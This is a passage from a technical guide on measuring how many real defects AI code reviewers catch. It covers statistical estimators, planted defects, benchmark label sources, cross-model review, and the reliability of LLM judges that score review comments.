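False findings, in contrast, raise the estimate. If A in the first example also reported 15 problems that weren't real, and nobody removed them, the formula would give 75 × 50 / 40, or about 94 defects. A team therefore has to verify the findings before using the formula. A total that looks reasonable may still result from two errors that partly cancel.

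Confirmed errors that a second model finds set an upper limit on the first model's recall, just as escaped defects do, but agreement between the models doesn't set a lower limit. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, of which Claude found 56, so Claude's recall was at most 56 out of 85, or 66%.

### Latent-class models

A latent-class model treats the true state of each change, defective or sound, as unknown. It estimates the prevalence of defects and the reviewers' error rates by finding the values that best explain how often each combination of verdicts occurs. Two reviewers produce four combinations (both flag, only A, only B, neither), but only three of the four frequencies are independent. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each reviewer's recall and specificity. With three reviewers, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

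That count works only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent once we know whether the change is defective. When two AI models tend to miss the same defects, their agreement makes the basic statistical model overestimate their accuracy. More elaborate versions also estimate the correlation between mistakes, using one or more extra parameters. This requires more ratings, and the estimates can be wrong if the correlation doesn't have the form the statistician chose.

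Zhang and Martinez tested a basic and an extended version on 52,500 judgments of whether an answer to a reasoning question was right, with human labels as the truth. A wrong answer that the model accepts is the equivalent of a missed defect. The basic version's 95% intervals for the rate of these errors excluded the true value in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The basic version also underestimated the combined error rate in all 42, because the models tended to give the same verdict all ten times and it treats such consistency as evidence of a low error rate.

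The extended version has one correlation parameter and needs at least five ratings per item. On the more balanced half of the benchmark, its intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.75, well within the range measured on real models, it underestimated a combined error rate of 25% by about 10 percentage points. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 56% of the time in those simulations. These tests used repeated answers from one model. For a panel of different reviewers, the method would need a separate error rate for each reviewer and possibly a separate correlation for each pair.

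Where the judges did better than chance, revealing the true labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in estimated prevalence from 12 percentage points to under 3. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because Zhang and Martinez picked the labelled items so that right and wrong answers appeared in representative proportions. Even so, a team that can afford five AI reviews of every change would probably learn more about recall by spending some of that money on labels.

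### A reviewer from another family

A second review can be worth paying for even if finding no defects proves little. paddo recommends using a model from a different company, and *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some controlled evidence on this. In the study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts without running the code and returned a final version. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

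| Author of the draft | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

In this test, the reviewer's strength seems to have mattered more than whether it came from a different model family. Claude wrote better code than Codex and was at least as good at reviewing both models' drafts. Codex repaired no more of Claude's drafts than Claude did and broke ten more, although ten failing drafts are too few to settle the matter.

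Song's results can be read the same way. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But on the 145 errors where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, and that difference was not significant.

Practitioners' records look more favourable to a panel of different models. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, studied one software team that sent its changes to several models. From about 185 reviewed items, he scored the 18 that involved code, had reviews from more than one model and had a reconciled answer key. Those 18 items contained 154 confirmed issues. Apart from Gemini 3.1, which found 15%, the models found 47% to 64% of the issues in the items they reviewed. Of the 154 issues, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model.

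Claude drafted the answer keys, and the project's maintainer reviewed them, with spot checks against the source code. Since Claude was also one of the reviewers, Stone declines to rank the better models. The keys consist almost entirely of issues the models found, so the recall figures are upper limits. Stone reports that average coverage rose from 33.6% with one provider to 57.1% with two. Part of that gain is an artefact, because the calculation counts an issue as missed even if the provider never reviewed the item. For example, Gemini found 6 of the 39 issues in the items it reviewed, but the average counts this as 6 out of 154.

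paddo's log is the more striking of the two and the harder to interpret. After Claude had reviewed a change, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed it too. Of 597 reports by these other models over five weeks, paddo could match 51 to a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of the 51, the second model reported a serious bug that held up on checking.

The figure of 29 in 51 counts reviews rather than changes, and not all 29 show that Claude missed a serious bug. Many were repeat reviews of the same change. The serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. Claude itself checked the findings and discarded about a quarter of them, but models asked to check a finding tend to accept invalid ones (see "Deciding whether a review comment matches a known defect"). paddo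 mentions most of these problems himself and calls the figures "a signal, not a benchmark". The log does show that Claude, at medium effort, passed some serious defects. One of these, which Codex and Grok each found independently, made the program count a refund twice after a payment timed out.

Neither record includes a second review by the same model, which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect of model family. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a case in which Codex and Claude Opus reviewed the same commit and each found things that the other missed. The researchers declined to call this a family effect, partly because they hadn't measured how much two runs of one model differ. In Song's data, two fresh Claude sessions had only 52% of their combined finds in common, compared with 46% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session. A team that adds another company's model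 might therefore have gotten most of the same variety by running the first model again.

A model from another family is a sensible choice for a second reviewer, since it costs about as much as running the first model again and may overlap less with it. There is only weak evidence that being from another family makes it catch more defects, so a team should compare it with a repeat run of the first model before relying on it.

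### When both models get the same question

Changing the model doesn't help if the instruction causes both reviewers to miss the defect. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* had five models write code for ten situations that commonly cause failures in production and then review their own code, over 3,000 trials. When asked for a general review, the models were fairly reliable at catching bugs in the code itself, such as wrong logic, but they caught critical failures that arise from how a program is deployed only 13% of the time. They caught these deployment failures 100% of the time when asked what would happen in the circumstances that trigger them.

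One task was to write a scheduler that runs jobs such as sending a daily email or charging a customer. The models' code worked if only one copy was running. If a company ran two copies, both would run every job, so customers could get two emails or be charged twice. When asked for a general review, four of the models never mentioned this problem and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. When asked about two copies behind a load balancer, which divides traffic between them, all five explained the problem.

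A team could not expect 100% recall in practice, because the question contains most of the answer. A model asked what happens when 1,000 clients retry at once may also warn about code that already spaces out its retries, so a fair test would ask the same questions about sound code and count the false alarms. But the low figure still shows why agreement can mislead. Almost any two of these models would have approved the scheduler after a general review, even if they came from different companies.

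The models differed on other failures. When clients retried in lockstep and overwhelmed a server, the detection rate in general reviews ranged from 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 63% for Codex 5.3, so a second model could have helped there. For failures like the scheduler's, a team would do better to add specific questions to the reviewer's instructions. It can write these questions only for failures it already has in mind, and its own past incidents are an obvious source.

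## Labelling defects by planting, expert review and pooling

Engineers can label defects by tracing past bug fixes and incidents back to the changes that caused them, but this covers only the defects that someone eventually noticed, often long after the merge. A team that can't wait, or that has too little history, can plant defects in sound code, use the problems that engineers report in real changes, or pool the reports of many people and tools. Each method produces a list of defects, and measured recall is the share of that list the AI reviewer finds. This figure will be wrong if the defects missing from the list are harder or easier to catch than the ones on it.

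### Planted defects

In error seeding, a team deliberately puts a known number of defects into a program. If the team plants 50 and the reviewer finds 30, recall on planted defects is 60%, and the team knows which 20 the reviewer missed. Song's 150 planted errors are an example.

Engineers also used seeding to estimate how many other defects a program contained:

estimated unplanted defects = unplanted defects found × defects planted / planted defects found

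If the reviewer in the example also finds 24 defects that nobody planted, the estimated total of unplanted defects is 24 × 50 / 30 = 40. This is the capture-recapture formula again, with the planted defects as the marked fish, and it has the same weakness. If the unplanted defects are harder to find and the reviewer finds only 30% of them, the true total is 80, not 40.

Mutation is an automatic form of seeding. A tool makes one small edit to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or deleting a function call, to produce a mutant. Programmers mostly use mutants to check whether their tests catch wrong code. A tool can easily make thousands of mutants, but some behave exactly like the original program, and counting those as missed defects would make recall look too low. One safeguard is to keep a mutant only if some test passes on the original code and fails on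 the mutant. This is harder for race conditions and missing permission checks, which few tests cover.

To test a code reviewer, the team should plant the defect among the lines that a real pull request adds. If the team submits the mutation on its own, the diff is one altered symbol with no apparent purpose, which would make almost any reviewer suspicious.

OpenAI trained and tested CriticGPT, an early AI code reviewer, on code written by ChatGPT into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The AI critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. However, a preference rate doesn't measure recall, and people had already detected the natural bugs in the study. The critics' good results on both kinds of bug are encouraging,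 but they don't establish that recall on inserted bugs predicts recall on natural ones.

Qodo, which sells an AI code reviewer, built a larger test of this kind for commercial products. *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes how the company took 100 merged pull requests from open-source projects, excluding any that developers had reverted or quickly fixed. An AI model edited each one to break the project's coding rules without changing what the program did. Qodo then injected one to three bugs into each pull request, such as logic errors, race conditions and resource leaks. In a final check, it added any problems it found that had not been planted. The benchmark has 580 issues.

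Each of the 100 pull requests has at most three injected bugs, so no more than 300 of the 580 issues can be injected bugs. The other 280 or more are mainly violations of coding rules, which leave the program working and so aren't defects in the sense used here. A reviewer that found all of these other issues and none of the injected bugs would still have a recall of at least 48%. Anyone using such a benchmark to decide whether to trust a reviewer with merges should calculate recall on the bugs alone.

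Qodo reports an F1 score of 60.1% for its own reviewer, ahead of seven competing products. That score is compatible with any recall from 43% (if every comment was right) to 100%. It may also understate the reviewer's precision, because Qodo counts any comment that matches nothing on the list as a false positive, even if the comment correctly identifies a natural defect that the final check missed.

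### Whether planted defects resemble real ones

In *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, Jai (2026) objects that an AI model invented the bugs in Qodo's benchmark, and that there is no evidence they are as subtle as real defects or occur in the same proportions. Jai writes for DeepSource, a competitor, and admits to having "skin in this game". But Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* concedes much of this, listing as a limitation that injected issues may not perfectly match the defects developers naturally write.

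The proportions of defect types are the easier part to correct. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of missing error checks and 30% of race conditions. If a team plants equal numbers of each, recall is 60%. If race conditions make up 80% of the team's real defects of these two types, recall on the real mix is 42%. A team with a record of past defects can weight its recall on each planted type by that type's share of the record.

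Subtlety is harder to correct for. Planted bugs may be easier to catch than real ones because someone who plants a bug changes the code but may leave the description, comments and tests as they were. If the description gives a limit of 5 retries and the code now allows 50, the reviewer only has to compare the two. An author model that had misunderstood the task would probably have put the wrong limit in the description and tests as well. The bias can also go the other way, for example if the team keeps only planted bugs that an earlier reviewer missed.

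Research on mutation offers some support both for and against using planted defects in place of real ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs. For 73% of the faults, the tests that exposed the real fault also exposed mutants that the other tests had missed. *Mutations: How Close Are They to Real Faults?* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) found that a typical real fault involves three or four tokens (names, symbols or numbers in the code) and is seldom equivalent to a traditional mutation. The two results are compatible, because a test can catch a small fault and a larger one in the same function for the same reason. But a mutant that is a fair substitute for a real fault in testing may still be a poor one in code review, because a reviewer reads the code instead of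 running it.

AI models can plant larger and more varied bugs than mutation tools can, which answers part of the objection. In Song's experiment, Claude also missed most of the errors it had planted itself, so planted defects are not always easy to find, at least for a model working from a general instruction. But the list still contains only failures that the planting model generated.

A team can test the objection on its own code by planting the same types of defect that appear in its bug history. If the reviewer catches 80% of planted race conditions but only 50% of the real ones, the team should use the lower figure. Planted defects are most useful where real examples are scarce. A team with only two real permission failures can't estimate a catch rate from them, but it can plant 100 more and at least find out whether the reviewer catches the straightforward ones.

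### Comments that people made in review

Engineers have already labelled many real defects by commenting on them. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 merged pull requests and the comments that human reviewers wrote on them. When eight AI models reviewed the same changes from the diff and a short summary, they found 15% to 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised.

Kumar concludes that AI review remains far below the performance of human experts, but the study didn't test any human experts. The people who wrote the comments have a recall of 100% because their comments are the list of issues to find. A second engineer reading the same changes would also miss some of those issues and raise others. For a fair comparison, that engineer would have to review the changes without seeing the comments and be scored in the same way as the models.

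*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides some evidence of how much experts differ. Four maintainers of open-source projects judged a set of pull requests that included 47 human-written changes the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47 changes. They were deciding whether to merge a change rather than listing its defects, but a defect list based on one engineer's opinion would probably be just as unstable.

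The way a benchmark selects its changes also limits what it can measure. Kumar required at least two substantive human comments on every pull request and kept about 12% of an initial 3,000. The set therefore has no changes that people passed without comment, so it can't be used to measure specificity. It leaves out every change whose only defect escaped the human reviewers, which is where an AI reviewer would be most valuable. A substantive comment may also concern design or taste, so a reviewer that doesn't raise the same point hasn't necessarily missed a defect.

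Kumar's low figures don't transfer to every AI reviewer either. All eight models did worse when given more context, but the most they received was about 2,500 tokens, or a few pages of text, whereas Anthropic's reviewer can search the surrounding code itself.

### How a longer list changes recall

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such lists can leave out. It started with 391 issues from human comments on 200 pull requests. Six AI models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the resulting 2,145 comments, at least two to each comment. This added 1,114 issues, raising the total by 285% to 1,505.

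Suppose people noted 100 issues in a set of changes and an AI reviewer finds exactly those 100. Its recall is 100%. If a closer look turns up 285 more issues, the list grows to 385 and the reviewer's recall falls to 26%, even though its comments haven't changed.

A longer list can also raise recall. A reviewer that found 20 of the original 100 issues and 150 of the 285 new ones would go from 20% to 44%. In general,

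true recall = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

where *c* is the share of all defects that are on the list, *r* is recall on the listed defects and *u* is recall on the unlisted ones. A test measures only *r*. In the first example, taking the 385 issues as complete, *c* is 0.26, *r* is 1 and *u* is 0.

If *u* equals *r*, an incomplete list doesn't distort the estimate of recall. A team can therefore estimate recall well from a short list if it is a fair sample of all the defects. A much longer list of only conspicuous defects will give a worse estimate, and adding more of them won't help.

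The AACR-Bench list is longer than the original but not complete. The engineers checked comments that models had written instead of searching the code themselves, so every added issue is one that at least one of the six models found. Zhang and colleagues then tested five models, all of which had contributed to the list. A new model might find real issues that none of the six had reported, and these would count as false positives.

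A model that contributed to the list could still score low on it, depending on how a team ran it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 43% of the issues when it had only the diff, title and description, but 10% when it worked as an agent that could explore the codebase. As an agent, it wrote about one-nineteenth as many comments, and its precision rose from 9% to 40%.

Two vendors may disagree about the recall of one product partly because the original list of known bugs was incomplete. Greptile, another seller of AI code review, tested its product on 50 pull requests, each with one known bug, and reported a recall of 82%. According to Jai, Greptile's competitor Augment Code later tested the product on the same five repositories and got 45%. Augment Code's *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on real-world PRs* explains that many of the pull requests contained several real issues missing from the original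 list, so the company added them.

The added issues alone could explain the fall. If Greptile's product caught 41 of the original 50 bugs and none of 41 added issues, its recall would drop from 82% to 45%. But the number of added issues in this example is invented, and Augment also applied its own scoring rules, so the cause isn't certain. Chance in the choice of pull requests is unlikely to explain the fall, since 82% on 50 bugs has a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 90%.

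A team can build a better list by asking engineers to review a sample of changes without seeing what any AI reviewer reported. Their list will still be incomplete, but it won't favour defects that a model has already found. Two engineers working separately will usually find more defects than one, and the defects that only one of them found give some idea of how much a single reader misses.

### Defect cards for repeated reviews

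So far each change has had one review, but developers often revise a pull request several times, and the correct findings change as they revise it. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 review tasks with a "defect card" for each labelled defect. The card records the defect's description, location, type and severity, and its state in each round of review.

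For example, the race between token renewal and logout would be "New" when a reviewer first raised it. If the author's first repair didn't work, the race would be "Open" in the next round. It would become "Resolved" once a later repair succeeded, and "Reopened" if another edit brought it back. A team can use these states to measure separately how often a reviewer misses a new defect and how often it accepts a repair that didn't work. Zheng and colleagues found that models struggled with both tasks and got worse with more rounds.

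An AI model made the cards by extracting the defects that human reviewers had raised in each round, merging repeated mentions and tracking each defect through later rounds. Zheng and colleagues ran this process three times and kept a task only if all three runs agreed. Six developers then checked the results.

"New" on a card means that a reviewer has just raised the defect, but the defect may have been in the code for several rounds, as in the Claude Code team's pull request with more than 50 rounds of review. If a team made cards from that history, and a better reviewer reported those defects in the first round, its correct reports would match no cards and be counted as false positives. To avoid this, the team should check when the faulty code first appeared and date the card from that round.

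Recall on MCR-Bench is probably too high because of how its tasks were selected. Zheng and colleagues removed pull requests that later turned out to have introduced bugs, using SZZ, an algorithm that traces a bug fix back to the change that caused the bug. This avoids changes whose labels are known to be incomplete, but every change it removes contained a bug that human reviewers had missed. Requiring three runs to agree may also remove ambiguous defects. In the remaining tasks, models were most likely to miss complex or inconspicuous defects, so a benchmark with fewer of these is easier. A team labelling its own history would do better to keep changes that were later found to have introduced bugs, and add those bugs to their cards.

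### Pooling and GitHub's ReviewBench

In pooling, a team collects the problems reported by different people, tools and models, merges duplicate reports and checks which problems are real. The method is common in tests of search engines, where nobody can read every document to find all the relevant ones.

GitHub released ReviewBench, a pooled benchmark, in October 2026. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, describe it as having "multi-source ground truth". An unrelated benchmark from July 2026 has the same name. Hollon (2026), in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*, built that one from trusted reviewers' comments on LangChain's own code.

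GitHub's ReviewBench has 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*. Its language mix and repository sizes reflect GitHub as a whole, but it has fewer tiny changes. GitHub collected candidate issues from human reviewers, follow-up code changes, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged duplicates and assessed the remaining issues against a common rubric. The issues that passed form the "golden set".

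The benchmark reports two versions of precision and recall, grounded and augmented. Grounded precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match an issue in the golden set, and grounded recall is the share of golden-set issues that the reviewer finds. The augmented versions also credit valid findings outside the golden set, and an AI judge decides which of these are valid (the next section covers such judges).

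Suppose the changes contain 200 defects, of which the golden set includes 100. A reviewer reports 90 findings, of which 60 match the golden set, 10 are real defects outside it and 20 are wrong. A natural way to calculate augmented recall is to add the 10 new defects to both the number found and the number known.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded precision | 60 / 90 | 67% |
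| Augmented precision | (60 + 10) / 90 | 78% |
| Grounded recall | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Augmented recall | (60 + 10) / (100 + 10) | 64% |
| True recall | (60 + 10) / 200 | 35% |

Augmentation has corrected precision here, because a person who checked all 90 findings would also accept 70. But it has raised recall, which should have fallen because the reviewer found only 10 of the 100 defects outside the golden set. The calculation includes those 10 defects but omits the 90 that the reviewer missed. Adding the same positive number to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 always makes it larger, so augmented recall calculated this way can never be lower than grounded recall.

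Augmented recall also has a different denominator for each reviewer, depending on what that reviewer found. Help Net Security reports that GitHub uses grounded recall as its main measure for comparing systems and the augmented figures to assess each one individually, which avoids this problem. A team could also add every confirmed new defect to the golden set and score all reviewers again. If a second reviewer had also found 60 of the original 100 but none of the 10 new ones, its recall would fall from 60% to 55%. The enlarged set would be fairer to both reviewers, but it would still lack the 90 defects that neither had found.

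A defect can enter the pool only if some source reports it. A pool made from the four models that never mentioned the duplicated jobs in Vagabond Research's scheduler would have no label for that defect, so missing it would not lower a reviewer's measured recall. Adding more models helps only if at least one of them finds a defect the others miss. GitHub's use of human comments and follow-up changes helps because an engineer may have repaired a defect that no model would have found.

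Recomputing a reviewer's recall without the defects that only it reported shows how much its score depends on its own contribution to the pool. If a model finds 60 of 100 pooled defects and was the only one to report 15 of them, its recall drops from 60% to 45 out of 85, or 53%. A team comparing this model with one that didn't contribute to the pool should use the lower figure. The check can't reveal defects that every contributor missed, so a small drop doesn't prove that the pool is complete.

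Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that, on ReviewBench, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review, compared with 61.3% for the best setup using one model. Stone's and paddo's records lacked a comparison of mixed and single-model reviews. The result modestly supports using two models, although the size of the possible error depends on how many critical bugs the set contains.

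The 66.2% is the pair's recall on the golden set, and its recall on all critical bugs could be lower or higher. If the golden set contains 80% of the critical bugs in those changes, the pair's true recall is between 53% (it finds none of the others) and 73% (it finds all of them). The comparison between the two setups can still be fair if neither has an advantage on the missing bugs. GitHub bases its final decisions on tests with users, where it measures recall by how much human review is still needed (see "Estimating recall on live changes by auditing what passed").

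### Choosing a source of labels

A team should use sources that leave out different defects, and report recall separately for each source. If a reviewer catches 85% of planted bugs, 60% of a pooled list and 35% of the defects behind past incidents, an average would hide these differences, which can show that the reviewer is weak on the defects that do the most harm.

| Source of labels | What it can establish | What it leaves out | Likely bias in recall |
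|---|---|---|---|
| Past bug fixes | Whether the reviewer catches defects that people later found and repaired | Defects caught before the merge, and those nobody has found | Too low if easy defects were caught earlier; too high if undiscovered ones are harder or the model saw the fixes in training |
| Incidents | Whether it catches defects that caused known harm | Defects that fail quietly or haven't failed yet | Either direction, and often too few cases for a reliable percentage |
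| Planted defects | Recall on chosen types of defect, with an exact total | Failures that nobody thought to plant | Usually too high; too low if the team kept only bugs that earlier reviewers missed |
| Comments from the original review | Whether it finds what human colleagues raised | Defects those colleagues missed or didn't mention | Too high if people missed the harder defects; too low if many comments concern taste |
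| Fresh reading by experts | Recall on defects that careful engineers can find without AI help | Defects that need more time, running the code or knowledge the readers lack | Usually too high, but less so with more readers and time |
| Model comments checked by experts | Whether it finds confirmed issues that other models can see | Defects that all the contributing models missed | Too high, especially for a model that contributed |
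| Pool of people, tools, models and later fixes | How reviewers compare on a broad common list | Defects that every source missed | Usually too high, but less so if the sources are really different |

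## Deciding whether a review comment matches a known defect

A team with a list of labelled defects still has to decide which of them the reviewer found. In the login example, suppose line 42 renews the user's token, and the defect is the race with a logout, which can leave the session active. The reviewer comments on line 42: "The token could be empty here, so add a check before renewing it." The token is never empty, and the check would leave the race in place. The comment shouldn't count as finding the defect, because it is on the right line but describes a different problem.

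### Matching by line, wording or meaning

The simplest rule counts any comment on or near the faulty line as a match. It would wrongly credit the empty-token comment, and more elaborate versions can make the same mistake. In Song's experiment, a finding needed two points to match a planted error, and naming the exact line earned three. A comment within five lines earned one point, plus another for the right type of error, so a nearby comment could match without sharing a word with the error's description.

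*Bigger Isn't Always Better* accepts a finding automatically if it is in the same file as the labelled defect, within five lines of it and of a compatible type ("bug" is compatible with "logic"). The empty-token comment passes all three tests. About 70% of cases are settled without a scoring judge, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scores only the ambiguous ones. The rule can also reject correct comments. If a reviewer explains the race in a comment on the logout function, which is in another file, the comment is counted as a false positive and never reaches the judge.

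One way to detect inconsistent matching is to check whether recall falls when two reviewers' findings are pooled. Pooling can't lower recall under a consistent rule, because every defect that either reviewer found is still found. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports a recall of 29.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone but 22.6% when its findings are pooled with Claude Sonnet 4.6's, so the two figures can't both come from one matching rule applied consistently.

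Another automatic method measures how many words the comment shares with the defect's description. Zheng and colleagues found that this undercounts valid comments, because reviewers describe the same defect in many ways. AI judges agreed with human decisions much better than word overlap did, and Gemini 3 Pro had an agreement score of 0.67.

| Method | "The token could be empty", on the right line | "Users can stay signed in after signing out", in another file |
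|---|---|---|
| Line | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
| Shared words | May accept, since both mention renewing a token | Probably rejects |
| Human reader | Rejects, if careful | Accepts |
| Scoring judge | Depends on the model and its instructions | Usually accepts |

An AI judge can be very accurate when the label is specific. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security independently compared 50 findings with known vulnerabilities and agreed on all 50. The judge agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two as matches. The researchers then checked every match the judge accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake.

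### What CR-Bench-v2 found about judges

Ordinary bugs are harder to match. Pereira and colleagues gave each of their three judges a description of the known bug, the names of the files changed in its fix, and one review comment with its location. The judge had to label the comment a bug hit, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. Only bug hits count towards recall. These are some of the recall figures for the same comments on 174 changes:

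| Reviewer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 26.4% | 31.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after revising its review | 32.2% | 34.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 21.3% | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, after revising its review | 28.2% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 7.5% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

With each of the three judges, all four models tested were found to catch more defects when they revised their own reviews, but the measured levels differed between judges. For GPT-5-mini, the gain was 6.9 points with Claude as the judge and 12.6 with DeepSeek. Pereira and colleagues therefore advise comparing reviewers under the same judge.

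Even then, judges can disagree about which reviewer is best. Claude scores GPT-5.2 four points higher than GPT-5-mini after revision, while the other two judges score GPT-5-mini about three points higher. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but a vendor that could choose its judge after seeing the results could pick one that ranks its preferred reviewer first.

Measured recall also depends on the judge's instructions. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the one-pass GPT-5.2 reviews had a recall of 31.0% under the standard prompt, 24.7% under a strict one and 23.6% under one intended to be lenient. Under the standard prompt, a comment matches if it "identifies or relates to the same issue", and the empty-token comment is arguably related to the race. Under the strict prompt, the comment must identify the same defect, edge case, incorrect behaviour or logical flaw.

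The judges' labels differed much more on which comments were useful, a category that includes both bug hits and valid suggestions. GPT-5.4 labelled 95.5% of GPT-5-mini's one-pass comments useful, while DeepSeek labelled only 36.6% useful.

Three expert developers independently labelled 60 review comments by GPT-5.2 to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. The judge matched the majority label on 43 comments (71.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 81%). On the other 17, its label matched none of the experts'. The experts also disagreed with each other, and their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

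The 71.7% also reflects disagreements between "valid suggestion" and "noise", which don't affect recall, so it doesn't measure how accurately the judge recognises known defects. But most of Claude's errors were bug hits that it downgraded to valid suggestions, which lowers recall. This fits the wider comparison, in which Claude gave the lowest recall for eight of the nine systems. The human study covered only one judge and one reviewer, so it can't show how accurate the judge is on other reviewers' comments.

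### The Alternative Annotator Test

If experts disagree this much, it may be unfair to expect a judge to match their majority every time. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) ask instead whether the judge could replace one of the experts. Their test leaves out one expert at a time and compares how well the judge and that expert agree with the others. The judge wins if a statistical test shows that its success rate is less than ε below the expert's, where ε is an allowance for the cost of the expert's time. With ε at 0.3, for example, the judge's rate may be up to 30 percentage points lower. A judge that wins against at least half of the experts passes.

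Claude Sonnet 4.5 won against none of the three experts when the allowance (ε) was 0.2 or below, two at 0.3 and all three at 0.5. Pereira and colleagues conclude that it is a justified substitute for an individual expert once the cost of expert labelling is counted, but it fails at 0.2, which they take as the minimum allowance for expert work of this kind.

The allowance makes sense for deciding who should do the labelling, but a cheaper judge doesn't make a recall figure more accurate. The test also doesn't measure how many true matches the judge rejects or how many false matches it accepts, and both numbers are needed to correct recall.

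The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which is awkward for a team that divides the work. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing a set of human labels for each item and replacing one with the judge's. The judge passes if the labels in these mixed sets agree about as well as those in the all-human sets. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the trials on real data.

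### Judges that accept wrong comments

The judge in the code-auditing study rarely accepted a false match, but the judges in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) often accepted invalid feedback. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback.

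Overall accuracy hides this problem, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected just 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto a piece of feedback raised this to 30.9%. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 judges.

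These models are now old, and their task was harder than matching. They had to decide whether the feedback was right without a trusted answer, whereas a judge that matches comments to labelled defects is given the answer. The results are more relevant to judges that check findings outside the list, as in ReviewBench's augmented metrics, or that confirm findings with no label at all. A team should measure its judge separately on each task.

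### How long reviews gain false recall

Even a judge that rarely accepts a false match can inflate recall a lot, because most benchmarks count a defect as found if *any* comment matches it. Suppose the judge wrongly matches 3% of unrelated comments to a given defect. If a reviewer misses that defect but writes ten comments on the change, the chance that the judge matches at least one of them to it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%.

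The table shows the effect on a reviewer whose true recall is 30%, assuming that the judge accepts every real match and that its errors are independent.

| Comments per change | Missed defects wrongly credited | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 32% |
| 3 | 9% | 36% |
| 10 | 26% | 48% |
| 20 | 46% | 62% |

Ten comments per change is realistic. When GPT-5.2 revised its reviews, it wrote about 1,600 comments on the 174 changes in CR-Bench-v2, or roughly nine per change. The inflation is smaller if the judge's errors cluster on a few vaguely described defects, but a small human study can't rule out the inflation. If people checked 60 unrelated comments and the judge had accepted none of them, its false-match rate could still be as high as 5%.

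A team can reduce the problem by showing the judge the whole review at once and asking which comment, if any, identifies the defect. It should also measure the judge's errors per defect, over the whole review, because recall is also calculated per defect.

### Correcting measured recall

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of error, it can correct the hit rate. Let *r* be the reviewer's true recall and *p* the share of labelled defects that the judge credits to the reviewer. The judge's sensitivity, *q1*, is the chance that it credits a defect the reviewer found. Its specificity, *q0*, is the chance that it withholds credit for a defect the reviewer missed.

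The judge credits a share *r* × *q1* of the defects correctly and a share (1 − *r*) × (1 − *q0*) wrongly, so

p = r × q1 + (1 − r) × (1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in *r* gives p = r × (q0 + q1 − 1) + 1 − q0, and therefore

r = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

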